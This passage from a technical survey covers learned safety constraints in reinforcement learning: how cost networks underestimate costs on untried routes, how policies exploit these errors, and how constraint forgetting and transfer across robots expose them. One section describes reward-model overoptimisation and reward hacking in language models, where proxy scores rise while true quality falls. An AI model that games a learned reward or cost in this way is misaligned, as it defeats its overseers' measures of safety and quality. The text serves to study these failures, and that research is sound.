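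The regulariser, which favours scores near 1, also affects unvisited pairs only through the shared parameters, because its sum runs over the same two sets of trajectories. Suppose we average the regulariser over each set, as in the likelihood, and give it a weight of 0.5. For trajectories with scores near 1, the upward push from the experts' set grows from 1 to 1.5, and the downward push from the learner's set shrinks from 1 to 0.5. Where experts and learner go equally often, the two pushes would cancel without the regulariser, but with it there is a net push towards "allowed". Unvisited pairs that resemble the pairs found there will tend to get high scores too.

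The budget has to be large enough to permit the small learned cost of the experts' own route, so it also permits any other route with an equally small learned cost.

### Three routes

Suppose a policy can reach its goal by three routes:

| Route | Reward | True cost | Learned cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the experts' route | 10 | 0 | 0.02 |
| B, a shortcut that earlier policies tried | 14 | 1 | 0.95 |
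| C, a shortcut that nobody tried | 13 | 1 | 0.05 |

Earlier policies took B, so the network could learn from their samples that experts avoid it. It had no samples from C, which resembles A. With a budget of 0.1, the learned cost of B is over the limit, while the learned costs of A and C are within it. A policy that must pick one route picks C, because C earns 13 and A earns 10. The true cost of C is 1, ten times the budget, and the whole violation comes from a route that was missing from the training data.

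Letting the policy choose at random does not help. It would take B about 5.6% of the time and C otherwise, which would use up the budget and raise the expected reward to about 13.06, but the true cost would still be 1.

A tighter budget of 0.03 would exclude C, but only because C's learned cost happens to be higher than A's. If extrapolation had given C a learned cost of 0.01, every budget that allows the experts' route would also allow C. Raising the penalty weight λ is no more reliable. With the penalised reward r − λĉ, the policy prefers C to B once λ exceeds about 1.1, but prefers A to C only once λ exceeds 100. The solver will not raise λ that far, because C already meets the budget.

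In principle, the likelihood contains evidence about C. The exact gradient weights each trajectory in proportion to exp(βr)ζ, and with β = 1 and the scores implied by the table, C gets about 84% of the total weight. An exact calculation would therefore lower C's score sharply. The practical algorithm instead estimates the gradient using samples from a trained policy, and if that policy never takes C, the estimate omits the largest term. This can easily happen when a policy improves through small changes to what it already does and gets no bonus for randomness, as in the settings that Anwar and colleagues list.

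### When the network forbids too much

Extrapolation can also make the learned cost too high. If C resembled B instead of A, the network would probably assign C a cost high enough to rule it out. If C were safe, the policy would then lose 3 units of reward unnecessarily.

Plain classifiers are especially prone to forbidding safe behaviour. Given enough data, a classifier trained on equal amounts of expert and learner behaviour scores each state-action pair by the experts' share of the visits to it. Suppose the experts keep to the left side of a wide, safe path and the learner keeps to the right. The right side then gets a score near 0, although it is safe. Training by likelihood also lowers scores where only the learner goes, but the regulariser can outweigh weak evidence of this kind. A plain classifier has no such regulariser. When Anwar and colleagues moved constraints to new robots, both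 the classifier and the adapted imitation method apparently forbade too much. The imitation method had matched the experts on the original task, so success in training does not rule out over-constraint.

A policy avoids routes that the network wrongly forbids, but moves towards wrongly allowed ones if the reward there is high. A network could therefore make both errors equally often and still underestimate the cost of the routes that policies end up taking.

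### How search finds the errors

The more unsafe routes there are, the more likely it is that at least one has a low learned cost. Suppose that n unsafe routes all pay more than the best safe one, and that the network independently scores each of them as safe with probability 0.01. The chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

which is 1% for one route, 63% for 100 and 99% for 500. To keep the chance below 5% with 500 routes, the network could misjudge each of them with a probability of only about one in ten thousand.

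The assumption of independence is unrealistic for a single network, which tends to give similar routes similar scores. If the 500 routes fell into 20 equal groups, with identical scores within each group, the chance that at least one route passes would be about 18%. However, if one passed, the other 24 in its group would too, which would make a passing route easier for the policy to find. Earlier policies have usually tried some of the most rewarding shortcuts, so training may already have corrected the network's scores for those.

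Nor does a policy test routes at random. It can follow a gradual rise in reward or fall in learned cost and reach an error that random trials would almost never hit. It can also get stuck on a safe route and never find an error that exists. The formula is thus a guide to how the risk grows, not an estimate for any real system. (The results of Wachi and colleagues on sampling, which do not assume separate routes, point the same way.)

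A similar selection effect occurs even when the cost function is known. Many algorithms train a cost critic, a second network that predicts how much cost will follow from an action. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) compares such predictions with true values, averaged over 1,000 episodes, for two standard algorithms. The critics underestimated cost, particularly during violations, and the paper attributes this to the policy's tendency to minimise cost. If the critic happens to predict too low a cost for an action, the policy chooses that action more often. When the cost function is itself learned, the critic's error adds to the constraint network's.

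### A price that rises without limit

A multiplier cannot make up for a cost of zero, even if it responds to real violations. Shmueli and Shperberg (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, prove this with a small counterexample. A policy chooses once between two actions, with a cost budget of 0. The safe action has reward 0 and true cost 0, and the unsafe action has reward 1 and true cost 1. The unsafe event is rare and never appeared in the training data, so the learned cost of both actions is 0.

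For any price λ, the penalised reward is 0 for the safe action and 1 for the unsafe one, and the policy chooses the unsafe one. In this example the multiplier depends on the measured true cost, so every violation raises it by the step size η:

λ ← λ + η(1 − 0)

The multiplier λ grows without limit and the policy never changes. Someone watching the training would see λ climbing and know that something was wrong. With a constraint learned from demonstrations, λ is updated using the learned cost, so in the same example it would stay at zero and the run would look like a success.

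Shmueli and Shperberg also measured how far off learned costs are in a working system. Their method trains teams of agents inside a world model, a learned simulator that predicts what happens next and what it costs. Unlike a constraint network, this model learns from recorded true costs. It still predicted too little cost in 17 of 18 runs, and the one exception had almost no real cost. The shortfall averaged 33% in a StarCraft battle between two groups of eight soldiers and 35% on a version of HalfCheetah with a speed limit.

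In the StarCraft battle, the part of the model that assigns costs was off by less than 1% of the real cost. The model's errors in predicting what would happen next were in the direction that makes the predicted cost too low, and they probably account for much more of the shortfall. This matters for methods that use simulated trajectories to help learn constraints, such as that of Zhang, Chou and Chiu, because a simulated route can appear to have a low cost even if the cost function is right. Shmueli and Shperberg could not calculate a safety margin to cover the gap because their data gave no useful limit on the errors in predicted movement.

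They also compared two ways of setting the multiplier in the StarCraft battle, with a limit of zero casualties. When the multiplier was based on the model's predicted cost, it reached 0.22 and the team lost about 2.5 soldiers per battle. When it was based on the real cost, it reached 0.54 and the team lost about 2.1. The win rate was 95% in both cases. The difference in losses is small for three runs of each, but the multiplier was higher with the real cost, as one would expect if predicted costs are too low.

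### Overoptimisation of learned reward models

Much of what researchers know about optimising against a learned model comes from reward models, which are networks trained on comparisons to predict which of two answers people prefer. Developers then train language models to score well on them. Overoptimisation begins when further training raises the score but lowers the real quality of the answers. The comparison with constraints is imperfect, because training pushes a learned reward as high as possible but only needs to keep a learned cost within budget.

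Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, set up the experiment that later work follows. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller "proxy" models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's preference labels. They then optimised answers for the proxy's score and tracked the gold score.

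Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one, a standard measure of how far the policy has moved. The gold score followed one curve when the proxy picked the best of n sampled answers and another under reinforcement learning:

best of n: d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d)

Here a and b are fitted constants that differ between the two methods. The first curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and would return to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this curve's form using up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it still fit in a later test with up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold scores.

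Gao and colleagues expect that most of the decline in the gold score comes from answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. A constraint network makes the same kind of error if it keeps predicting "allowed" beyond its last samples. Random noise in the proxy does not easily explain the decline. If the proxy's score is the true score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, such noise makes progress slower than it looks but cannot reverse it, because the expected true score still rises with the proxy's. With equal variances, it rises half as much.

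Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much improvement a given amount of data can support. In their theoretical model, the true rewards of all possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Let M be the number of comparisons, K the largest permitted KL divergence, and p the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The expected gain over the original policy is then at most

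σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The part with M follows because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and, since rewards are independent, carry no information about any other answer. A policy can therefore gain only by choosing well among the compared answers, and the expected maximum of many normal draws grows very slowly with their number. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit from about 3.8σ to 5.2σ. Moving the policy farther from the original without more data does not raise the limit and risks overoptimisation.

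The experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. For each proxy, Aouad and colleagues drew up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score at any sample count. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, so the results for that proxy are stronger evidence for slow growth than for the exact formula. For the two larger proxies, the square-root curve fitted better than the curve in log M.

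Real answers and routes are not independent, which is why a network can learn about places where it has no data. But anything it gets right about shortcut C depends on how C resembles A and B, because no samples came from C.

Overoptimisation also occurs when the proxy is a capable language model. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on medical questions. One language model graded its answers against lists of criteria, and every 20 steps a stronger one graded its answers to a separate set of questions. On those questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the weaker judge's score kept rising to 72%. The gap widened from 29 to 44 percentage points. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by 21.5 points from its peak, to about 46%. Using a different random half of the criteria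 at each step reduced that fall to 16.4 points, which suggests that a fixed target is part of the problem. The stronger judge is also a model and may be biased, but a constant bias could not explain why its score fell while the weaker judge's score rose.

The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes similar declines in methods that train a policy directly on preference data.

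An imperfect proxy does not always lead to a decline, however. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant. It ranks all answers correctly, so choosing the top-scoring one never does systematic harm, however many answers are sampled. The harm depends on whether the proxy's errors favour the behaviour that optimisation selects. But a learned cost can rank every policy correctly and still be too low to enforce the budget.

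*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) identifies a common reason why cost models learned from people's comparisons underestimate costs. True costs often have a heavy tail, because one accident leads to others. For example, a robot that hits an obstacle is more likely to be in danger soon afterwards. Suppose the budget is 1, nine out of ten trajectories have a cost of 0, and the tenth has a cost of 20. The average cost is then 2, twice the budget. A model that gives the tenth trajectory a cost of 6 still ranks it worst and labels it unsafe, but the average is now 0.6, so the policy appears to be within budget.

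The usual loss function does little to correct a learned cost that is too low. It raises the learned cost of an unsafe trajectory, but its gradient shrinks as the cost rises above the budget, and is less than 1% of its maximum when the cost is 5 above the budget. Li and colleagues therefore add a margin, so that the gradient shrinks only once the cost is well above the budget. They prove that this makes the tail of the learned costs heavier. The correction needs trajectories that someone has labelled unsafe, which expert demonstrations don't contain.

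## When further training corrects the error and when reuse exposes it

Further training can correct a learned cost that is too low in an unvisited place. If the constraint network is still training when a policy exploits the error, that policy supplies the missing samples, and the next update can raise the cost.

### One more round with three routes

In the three-route example, the policy chose the untried shortcut C because its learned cost of 0.05 was within the budget of 0.1. The algorithm of Anwar and colleagues next samples trajectories from that policy. These all take C, while the demonstrations all take A, so the update lowers the score of C and raises that of A. Once the learned cost of C exceeds the budget, only A fits within it. The policy then switches to A and earns a reward of 10, as the experts do.

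The update would be the same if C were safe and the experts had never noticed it, because the only evidence against C is that the experts did not take it despite its higher reward.

The correction starts slowly. The network's last operation is a sigmoid, ζ = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and the derivative of log ζ with respect to z is 1 − ζ, which is the learned cost. The downward push is therefore weakest on the routes that the network scores as most clearly allowed. If each route had its own z and each update were a plain gradient step of size 1, the learned cost of C would need 12 steps to rise from 0.05 to above 0.1. From 0.001 it would need about 1,000. A plain classifier pushes with strength ζ instead, and would need one step and five steps respectively. (Anwar and colleagues used an optimiser that rescales its steps, so their actual numbers would differ.)

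The correction can also stop early. A policy that must choose one route stops taking C as soon as C's learned cost passes 0.1, and after that no sample raises that cost. A policy that may choose at random can keep taking C on some runs, up to 17% of them when the learned cost is 0.5, so the correction continues longer.

This correction requires a learner that can act in the environment or a simulator, enough sampling to find C, and further updates to the network afterwards. On a real robot, the runs that supply the correction violate the true constraint.

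Freezing the network ends this correction, because a later policy can then take an unsafe shortcut any number of times without changing the shortcut's score. When training uses a fixed dataset, the correction never starts, because no policy tries C. Anwar and colleagues leave learning from recorded data alone to future work, as do Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2023) in *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*.

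When the reward or robot body changes, one could keep training the constraint network in the new task, but the old demonstrations would no longer be a fair comparison. If the goal has moved, the learner ends its runs at the new goal, where the recorded experts never went, so the update would start to forbid the goal itself. Further correction needs new demonstrations, and people usually reuse a constraint to avoid collecting them.

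### How a corrected cost can fall again

After the policy has moved to A, the updates contain no samples from C, but they still change C's score through the shared parameters. Since the regulariser favours high scores on A, and C resembles A, the learned cost of C could drift back below the budget.

Peng and Billard (2024) observed this in *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay* and named it constraint forgetting. They ran the 2021 algorithm on a task in which a point robot must get around an irregular obstacle to reach a target. By iteration 18, the network had marked most of the forbidden area. By iteration 26, the policy was close to the demonstrations, and the network had gone back to marking part of that area as allowed. By iteration 30, the policy had shifted into that part and was violating the true constraint. This single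 illustrated run shows that forgetting happens, but not how often. The grid algorithm of Scobee and Sastry cannot forget in this way because it never removes a constraint.

Peng and Billard's remedy is to save the sampled states with the lowest scores in each round, between a fifth and a half of those the network forbids, and to keep using them as examples of forbidden states in later rounds. When they removed this memory from their method, its accuracy on the obstacle task kept oscillating after about two million steps. On an Ant task with a single straight wall, the memory made little difference, probably because one wall is easy to relearn.

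A memory can also preserve mistakes. The method in a follow-up by Peng and Billard (2024), *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, stores mainly states that lie farther than a chosen distance from every demonstration. In a task where a robot arm reaches around tall cylinders, the network marked 94% of the truly forbidden space as forbidden, but only 48% of the space it marked was truly forbidden. The policy broke the true constraint in about 0.5% of its steps. The distance rule probably accounts for some of the wrongly marked space, since a visited state can be far from every demonstration and still be safe.

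Training can also store past policies instead of states. Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, keep every policy from earlier rounds. Each update looks for the cost function that maximises the cost of the lowest-cost policy in this set while keeping the experts within budget. The policy that took C stays in the set, so each later update still accounts for the cost of C. They prove that this procedure converges to a policy that behaves like the expert, if the expert's policy is the only optimal one. For practical use, they replace the set with a weighted mixture that favours policies unlike the expert's. This version has no convergence guarantee, although it converged in their experiments. The theorem covers only behaviour under the training reward, and the set contains no information about routes that none of its policies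 took.

A policy that returns to a forgotten region does harm, but it does not meet the coverage requirement in the definition of exploitation because the learner has already visited that region.

### Transfer to other robots and tasks

When Anwar and colleagues reused the Ant's frozen constraint on the Point robot and the Ant with two disabled legs, both robots reached expert-level reward over five random seeds. The constraints from the two comparison methods led to no violations but low rewards.

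The usual explanation is that the comparison methods forbid too much, but the classifier's results may have another cause. When Peng and Billard reran the original HalfCheetah experiment, the classifier located the forbidden region about as accurately as the 2021 method, yet its policy earned less reward. A classifier gives a score of about 0.5 to a state that both the experts and the learner visit, so some learned cost remains even on the expert's own path. With a budget of zero, that cost makes the multiplier λ keep rising. Treating only scores below 0.2 as forbidden stopped the rise and restored the reward. The same problem may have occurred in the transfer tests, which the rerun did not include.

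Baert and colleagues repeated both transfers with ten seeds. Their own method, which penalises features more heavily if they appear in the learner's trajectories but not in the experts', did slightly better than the 2021 method. On both reward and violations, these two did far better than the adapted imitation method and the method of Liu and colleagues, which learns a distribution over constraints. The adapted imitation method thus committed no violations in one laboratory's transfer test but a considerable number in another's, which suggests that its behaviour depends heavily on implementation details. These violations do not establish exploitation, because the evaluation ends a run at the first violation and so cannot show whether the policy would have gained reward from it.

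In all these tests, the robot must not go behind the line x = −3. The Point robot earns its reward by circling at a distance of 10 from the origin, so it meets the line about 9.5 units to one side. If the Ant never went that far out, the network extrapolated correctly, but almost any network that had learned the line near the origin would. The Ant with disabled legs has the same reward as the original Ant, which favors the same forbidden side, where the network already has samples. Neither test includes a hazard that was unattractive during training and became attractive later, so neither could have exposed an error like the one at the ford. Baert and colleagues acknowledge that current benchmarks use simple constraints, often limits on location, and call for harder ones.

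In a demonstration by Peng and Billard, a robot arm learned to avoid four cups and then avoided them again with shifted starting points and goals. The cups stayed in place, so this too tests a boundary the network had already learned.

Jang, Song and Park (2023), in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, changed more between training and test. In one simulated task, an agent carries an object on a tray and must not let it tilt by more than 15 degrees. The constraint was learned from 32 demonstrations with a bar-shaped object, and the tests used three kinds of object in 6,000 settings, half of them with starts and goals unlike the demonstrated ones. The 2021 method did about as well as most others when starts and goals resembled the demonstrations, but its success rate fell sharply with new objects. The 2021 method also violated the constraint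 more often than Jang and colleagues' method on new curves in two other tasks, following a curved wall at a set distance and wiping a curved surface with enough force.

Jang and colleagues attribute this to constraints that still contain parts of the old task. For example, a network that learns from experts who always move right may learn to penalize moving left, which helps it reproduce the demonstrations but interferes when the new goal is on the left. They measured how strongly each learned constraint correlated with the task reward in 100 simple reaching problems. The correlation was high for the existing methods and near zero for theirs. Their method learns one overall reward, separates out the largest possible task part, and uses the remainder as the constraint. It reached a success rate of 89.1% on the tray task, but it requires someone to choose which features may count as part of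 the task.

An adapting multiplier cannot repair this kind of error, because it also rescales the part of the cost that belongs to the old task.

### Why the constraint depends on the expert's brakes

Even a perfectly learned constraint may be wrong for an agent with a different body. A vehicle travelling at speed v and braking at a constant rate b needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop. From 20 m/s, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 25 m and a truck that brakes at 4 m/s² needs 50 m, so only the car can stop before a wall 30 m ahead.

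In control engineering, the failure set is the set of states in which the accident has already happened. The backward reachable tube is the larger set of states from which the controller can no longer guarantee that the accident will be prevented. The car and the truck have the same failure set, contact with the wall, but the truck's tube is larger and includes being 30 m from the wall at 20 m/s.

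Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, prove that constraint learning recovers the tube. An expert who always avoids the failure set must also avoid the tube, since entering it leads to failure. The best policies are therefore the same whether the expert was told to avoid the failure set or the tube, and no demonstration can show which instruction the expert received. Before the learner has a constraint, it drives into the tube, and the network then forbids this behavior because the learner does it and the expert doesn't.

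The theorem covers a single exact round, in which a classifier gives each state the cost

ĉ(s) = log(ρ_L(s)/ρ_E(s))

where ρ_L and ρ_E are the rates at which the learner and the expert visit s. The cost is infinite where the learner goes and the expert never does. The proof assumes that both behave randomly enough for the learner to visit every state and the expert to visit every state outside the tube. Under that assumption there is no ford, because every state is inside the training coverage. The theorem thus describes what the network would learn with complete data.

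Qadri and colleagues tested how closely an ordinary network approaches this by simulating a car that steers around a circular obstacle. One version of the car had strong controls, and the other had less than half that control range. They learned a constraint for each version from about 200 demonstrations and computed the true tubes separately on a fine grid. The learned constraints resembled the tubes, and the less agile car had the larger one. They attribute the remaining errors to places the experts rarely visited. They add that the difference between the tube and the failure set had gone unnoticed because earlier work mostly used agile systems, for which the two are nearly the same.

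Reusing the truck's constraint for the car is safe but overly cautious, since at 20 m/s the car must keep 50 m from the wall when 25 m would be enough. Whether the car's constraint keeps the truck safe depends on how one uses it. Suppose the truck is 30 m from the wall at 20 m/s and brakes as hard as it can. The car's constraint allows this state. After 10 m, the truck has slowed to 17.9 m/s, which is the car's limit at 20 m from the wall, but it needs another 40 m to stop. From there, every state violates the constraint until the truck crashes. Checking only the current state therefore detects the problem too late to prevent the crash.

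Training a policy for the truck's own dynamics avoids this, provided the policy must never enter a forbidden state. The truck can satisfy the car's constraint throughout its braking only if it starts at least 50 m away, which is its own true limit. If it starts at 30 m, no policy can satisfy the constraint. Qadri and colleagues reach the same conclusion for transfers from a highly agile system, but expect the policy to be too cautious when the original system is only moderately agile. The braking example shows no excess caution, and there should be none when one tube contains the other, because a system that can stay outside its own larger tube also stays outside the smaller one.

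This error differs from exploitation because the state is inside the demonstration support. The experts drove at a gap of 30 m many times, and the network's score for the state is right for their car. More demonstrations from the same car would not help, and a detector that receives only speed and distance would not flag the state as unfamiliar. The missing information is the braking power. Qadri and colleagues suggest collecting demonstrations from systems with different dynamics and forbidding only what all the learned constraints forbid, which would approximate the failure set. A policy for a new vehicle would still have to plan for that vehicle's stopping distance.

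### Learned constraints in barrier functions

The dependence on dynamics is an advantage when the robot stays the same. A control barrier function is a function B of the state that is non-negative on a safe set and limits how fast the system may approach the edge of that set. A filter built on it changes a controller's command as little as possible while ensuring

dB/dt + κ(B) ≥ 0

where κ is an increasing function with κ(0) = 0. At the edge, B is zero and may not fall any further, so the system stays inside. This works only if the safe set excludes states from which failure is inevitable, and those are the states that an ideal learned constraint forbids.

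In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, Yang and Sibai (2025) train a constraint network on demonstrations, use it to label new simulated states as safe or unsafe, and train a neural barrier function on those labels. For comparison, they train another barrier function on the same kind of data with the true labels, so any difference between the two comes mainly from errors in the learned constraint.

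| Task | Collisions, learned labels | Collisions, true labels | Goal reached, learned labels | Goal reached, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot that can move in any direction | 0% | 0% | 80.6% | 86.2% |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.2% | 0.6% | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Car at fixed speed | 1.8% | 0.3% | 97.6% | 99.6% |
| Quadrotor | 17.1% | 1.5% | 77.2% | 98.0% |

The learned labels were nearly as good as the true ones for the pendulum and the car, but not for the quadrotor, which has six state variables and must avoid the ground. Two earlier methods for learning barrier functions from demonstrations did much worse on the quadrotor, with collision rates of 66% and 75%.

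Part of the quadrotor's problem came from how the learner gathered its samples. To save time, Yang and Sibai had it choose commands from a coarse grid during training. When they instead retrained the barrier function in every round and used it to choose the commands, the collision rate fell by almost half, to 9.3%, and the success rate rose to 87.6%, without any new demonstrations.

For the robot that moves in any direction, the constraint network also classified areas far from the obstacle as unsafe, which the experts had seldom visited. This may explain why the robot reached its goal less often than with true labels. The results also depend strongly on the threshold that separates safe from unsafe scores, which Yang and Sibai set between 0.3 and 0.6 according to the task. They recommend trying several values on validation data, which requires someone who can recognise an unsafe run.

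## Returns above the expert's as a sign of a missed constraint

A high reward can be a sign of an unsafe run when nobody is there to recognise one. If the experts earn as much as anyone safely can, a policy that earns more must be breaking their constraint somewhere, even if the constraint network scored every step as allowed.

Chou, Berenson and Ozay built a method on this argument in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018), three years before Anwar and colleagues introduced their constraint network. The robots in the 2018 paper minimise a quantity such as path length, so any route that is shorter than the expert's and respects the robot's known limits must break the unknown constraint.

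The argument assumes that the expert's policy earns J_safe, the highest expected reward possible within the true budget. It also assumes that the observer knows the reward function and that the new policy performs the same task, with the same starting states, dynamics and time limit. No policy within budget can earn more than J_safe, so J(π) > J_safe implies J_c(π) > α. The reward requirement in the definition of exploitation therefore already guarantees that the true cost is over budget. A policy can also go over budget without earning more than J_safe, as the traveller who took the ford for a reward of 2 did.

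When returns depend partly on chance, the comparison must use expected returns. If the expert's safe route yields 8 or 12 with equal probability, a run that yields 12 exceeds the expert's average of 10 without breaking any rule.

### Lemma 1 and its proof

Zhang and colleagues prove a version for short stretches of a trajectory, in a deterministic environment with a hard constraint. Take a window of H steps that starts from the expert's state at time i, and replace the expert's actions in it with some other sequence. The score of a sequence is

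(discounted reward during the H steps) + γᴴ V*(x_H)

where x_H is the state at the end of the window and V*(x_H) is the most that a safe trajectory can still earn from there in the remaining time. If no safe trajectory exists from x_H, V* is minus infinity. Lemma 1 states that if the expert's trajectory is the best safe one, and the new sequence has a higher score than the expert's actions, then at least one step in the window violates the true constraint.

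The proof is by contradiction:

1. From time i onwards, the expert's actions are the best safe way to continue, since a better way would improve the whole trajectory. Their score therefore equals the reward that the expert goes on to earn.
2. Assume that the new sequence has a higher score but that all its steps in the window are safe. Its score is not minus infinity, so a safe continuation from x_H exists.
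3. Join the new sequence to the best such continuation. The result is a safe trajectory that earns more from time i than the expert does.
4. This contradicts step 1, so at least one step in the window is unsafe.

If the expert earns 10 from time i onward, and a new sequence earns 6 in the window and can safely earn 5 afterwards, the new sequence's total of 11 proves a violation. If it could safely earn only 3 afterwards, its total of 9 would not prove a violation, even if the expert had earned much less than 6 in the window.

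V* is minus infinity in the backward reachable tube that Qadri and colleagues describe, the set of states from which the truck can no longer stop before the wall. A window that ends there has no safe continuation, so the lemma does not apply to it. In practice V* is unknown, and an estimate fitted to safe experts will not return minus infinity. A learner may therefore flag a window even though the crash comes only after the window ends. This does little harm, since a policy should avoid those states anyway.

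### Which step was unsafe?

A return above the expert's proves that a violation occurred, but not where. Chou and colleagues quantify how little this reveals by dividing the space into G cells, each either safe or unsafe, which gives 2ᴳ possible unsafe sets. If an unsafe trajectory passes through T cells and the first and last are safe, it rules out only the sets in which all T − 2 cells in between are safe. With T = 12, that is about one set in a thousand. If the trajectory differs from a safe demonstration in just one cell, that cell must be unsafe, which rules out half of the sets.

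Chou and colleagues therefore vary short pieces of a demonstration and hold the rest fixed. Their follow-up, *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2019), keeps this approach but no longer requires explicit equations for the robot's dynamics.

Even when applied perfectly, this argument may not identify exactly which cells are unsafe. On a five-by-five grid with a U-shaped obstacle, four safe demonstrations were consistent with 256 possible sets of unsafe cells. Adding all the routes shorter than the demonstrations reduced this to three. The remaining sets differ on two cells, at least one of which is unsafe. More demonstrations would not show whether one or both are unsafe, because no task on that grid has a shorter route through only one of them.

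### Imperfect experts, rewards and models

Human experts are rarely optimal. If a driver's route is 110 metres long and may be up to 10% longer than the best safe route, the best one could be 100 metres. A 105-metre route could therefore be safe, and only routes under 100 metres are certainly unsafe. Chou and colleagues tested a softer rule on recordings of people steering around a box in a driving simulator. They treated routes with a cost below 90% of the demonstration's as certainly unsafe, and reduced the probability of being unsafe steadily to zero between 90% and 100%. The resulting map had the largest error of all their experiments, which they expected because some labels were bound to be wrong. *Learning General Continuous Constraint from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) treats the learner's trajectories more cautiously, as only potentially unsafe.

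Experts who break the rules cause the opposite error. *TraCeS* (2025), which presents a method for learning from safety feedback on whole trajectories, notes that real demonstration sets may contain unsafe as well as suboptimal trajectories. If experts break the constraint by taking the lower bridge half the time, for a reward of 10 instead of 9, they average 9.5. A policy that takes it 40% of the time earns 9.4, which is below the experts' average, so comparing returns does not reveal its violations.

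Assuming that the reward is known is also a strong assumption. If an expert takes the upper bridge only for its view, we would wrongly conclude that the faster bridge is dangerous. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related case, in which experts with different objectives obey the same constraints. It infers the shared constraints and the individual preferences together. However, the survey by Liu and colleagues notes that infinitely many combinations of reward and constraint can explain the same trajectories. One method it covers gets a unique answer by assuming that both are linear in their parameters.

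Finally, the learner needs accurate predictions of what the alternative actions would have led to. If a learned model predicts that the sequence above can earn 5 after the window when it can really earn only 3, the total comes out as 11 instead of 9, and the learner may forbid safe behaviour. If the prediction is too low, the learner misses a real violation.

### ICSDICE searches a fixed dataset

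*Learning Constraints from Offline Demonstrations via Superior Distribution Correction Estimation* (Quan, Xu and Liu, 2024) applies the argument without letting the learner act in the environment. Its method, ICSDICE, starts from a dataset of expert trajectories and other behaviour. It works with visitation distributions, which give the share of discounted time a policy spends in each state-action pair. A distribution is superior if some policy can produce it and it earns more reward than the experts' distribution. Under a hard constraint, every superior distribution must include at least one forbidden pair.

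As Liu and colleagues describe it, one can therefore estimate the superior distributions and assign a positive cost to at least one pair in each, choosing pairs that the experts did not visit. To find a distribution ρ with a high return, the method maximises

E_ρ[r] − β D(ρ ‖ ρ_O)

over distributions that are consistent with the dynamics and avoid pairs with a positive cost. Here ρ_O is the distribution of the dataset, D measures how far ρ departs from it, and β sets the weight of that penalty. ICSDICE also encourages sparse costs, much like the minimal-constraint principle.

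The penalty keeps the search close to recorded behaviour, where the estimates are most reliable, but it also limits which violations the method can find. In the three-route example, the method would learn a cost on B from a dataset with runs over A and B, but the penalty discourages any distribution that uses the untried shortcut C. Someone must also have collected the runs over B, and Zhang and colleagues object that this can be difficult or dangerous on real systems.

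### CF-KKT invents the unsafe runs

Zhang and colleagues' method, CF-KKT, needs only safe demonstrations. It fits a dynamics model to the experts' transitions, then trains a constraint network whose output is positive for forbidden states and zero or negative for allowed ones.

Part of the training uses the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, a standard test for an optimum under constraints. If a small change of action would have raised the expert's reward, either the dynamics or the constraint must have prevented it. The loss is high when the network's constraint does not account for the missed reward, or when the network forbids what the expert did. The exact conditions link all the steps of a trajectory. Training with them failed numerically on two robot tasks and led to very poor reward on the others, so Zhang and colleagues apply an approximate version to one step at a time.

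The rest of the training follows Lemma 1. The method makes 64 variants of each 24-step window of expert data by adding random noise to the commands. The dynamics model predicts where each variant and the expert's own commands lead. The method scores each prediction as in the lemma, but replaces V* with a network trained on the experts' later rewards. If a variant scores higher than the expert's commands, the constraint network learns to give that variant's states a positive average output.

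The noise used to create the variants is large, although Zhang and colleagues describe the variants as near the demonstrations. In the robot tasks, commands range from −1 to 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 2. If the expert's command is 0, about 62% of the noisy commands end up at one of the limits. The dynamics model was trained only on expert behaviour, so it must then extrapolate.

Zhang and colleagues checked the labels against the true rules in five robot tasks. Between 92% and 100% of the flagged variants contained at least one forbidden state, and between 75% and 100% of all their states were forbidden. In the Walker task, 97% of the flagged states were forbidden, but so were 74% of the states in the benchmark's collection of suboptimal behaviour, which serves as a baseline. The difference was much clearer in the Ant task with a speed limit, where the figures were 85% and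 23%. Zhang and colleagues give no such figures for the variants that the score rejected, so it is unclear how much the comparison of returns contributed and how much the noise alone would have achieved.

The check also shows that violations are hard to locate. On HalfCheetah, none of the flagged variants broke the rule at the first step, while 83% did at the last step. Training still raises the average over the whole window, including those safe first steps.

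### When the form of the rule is known

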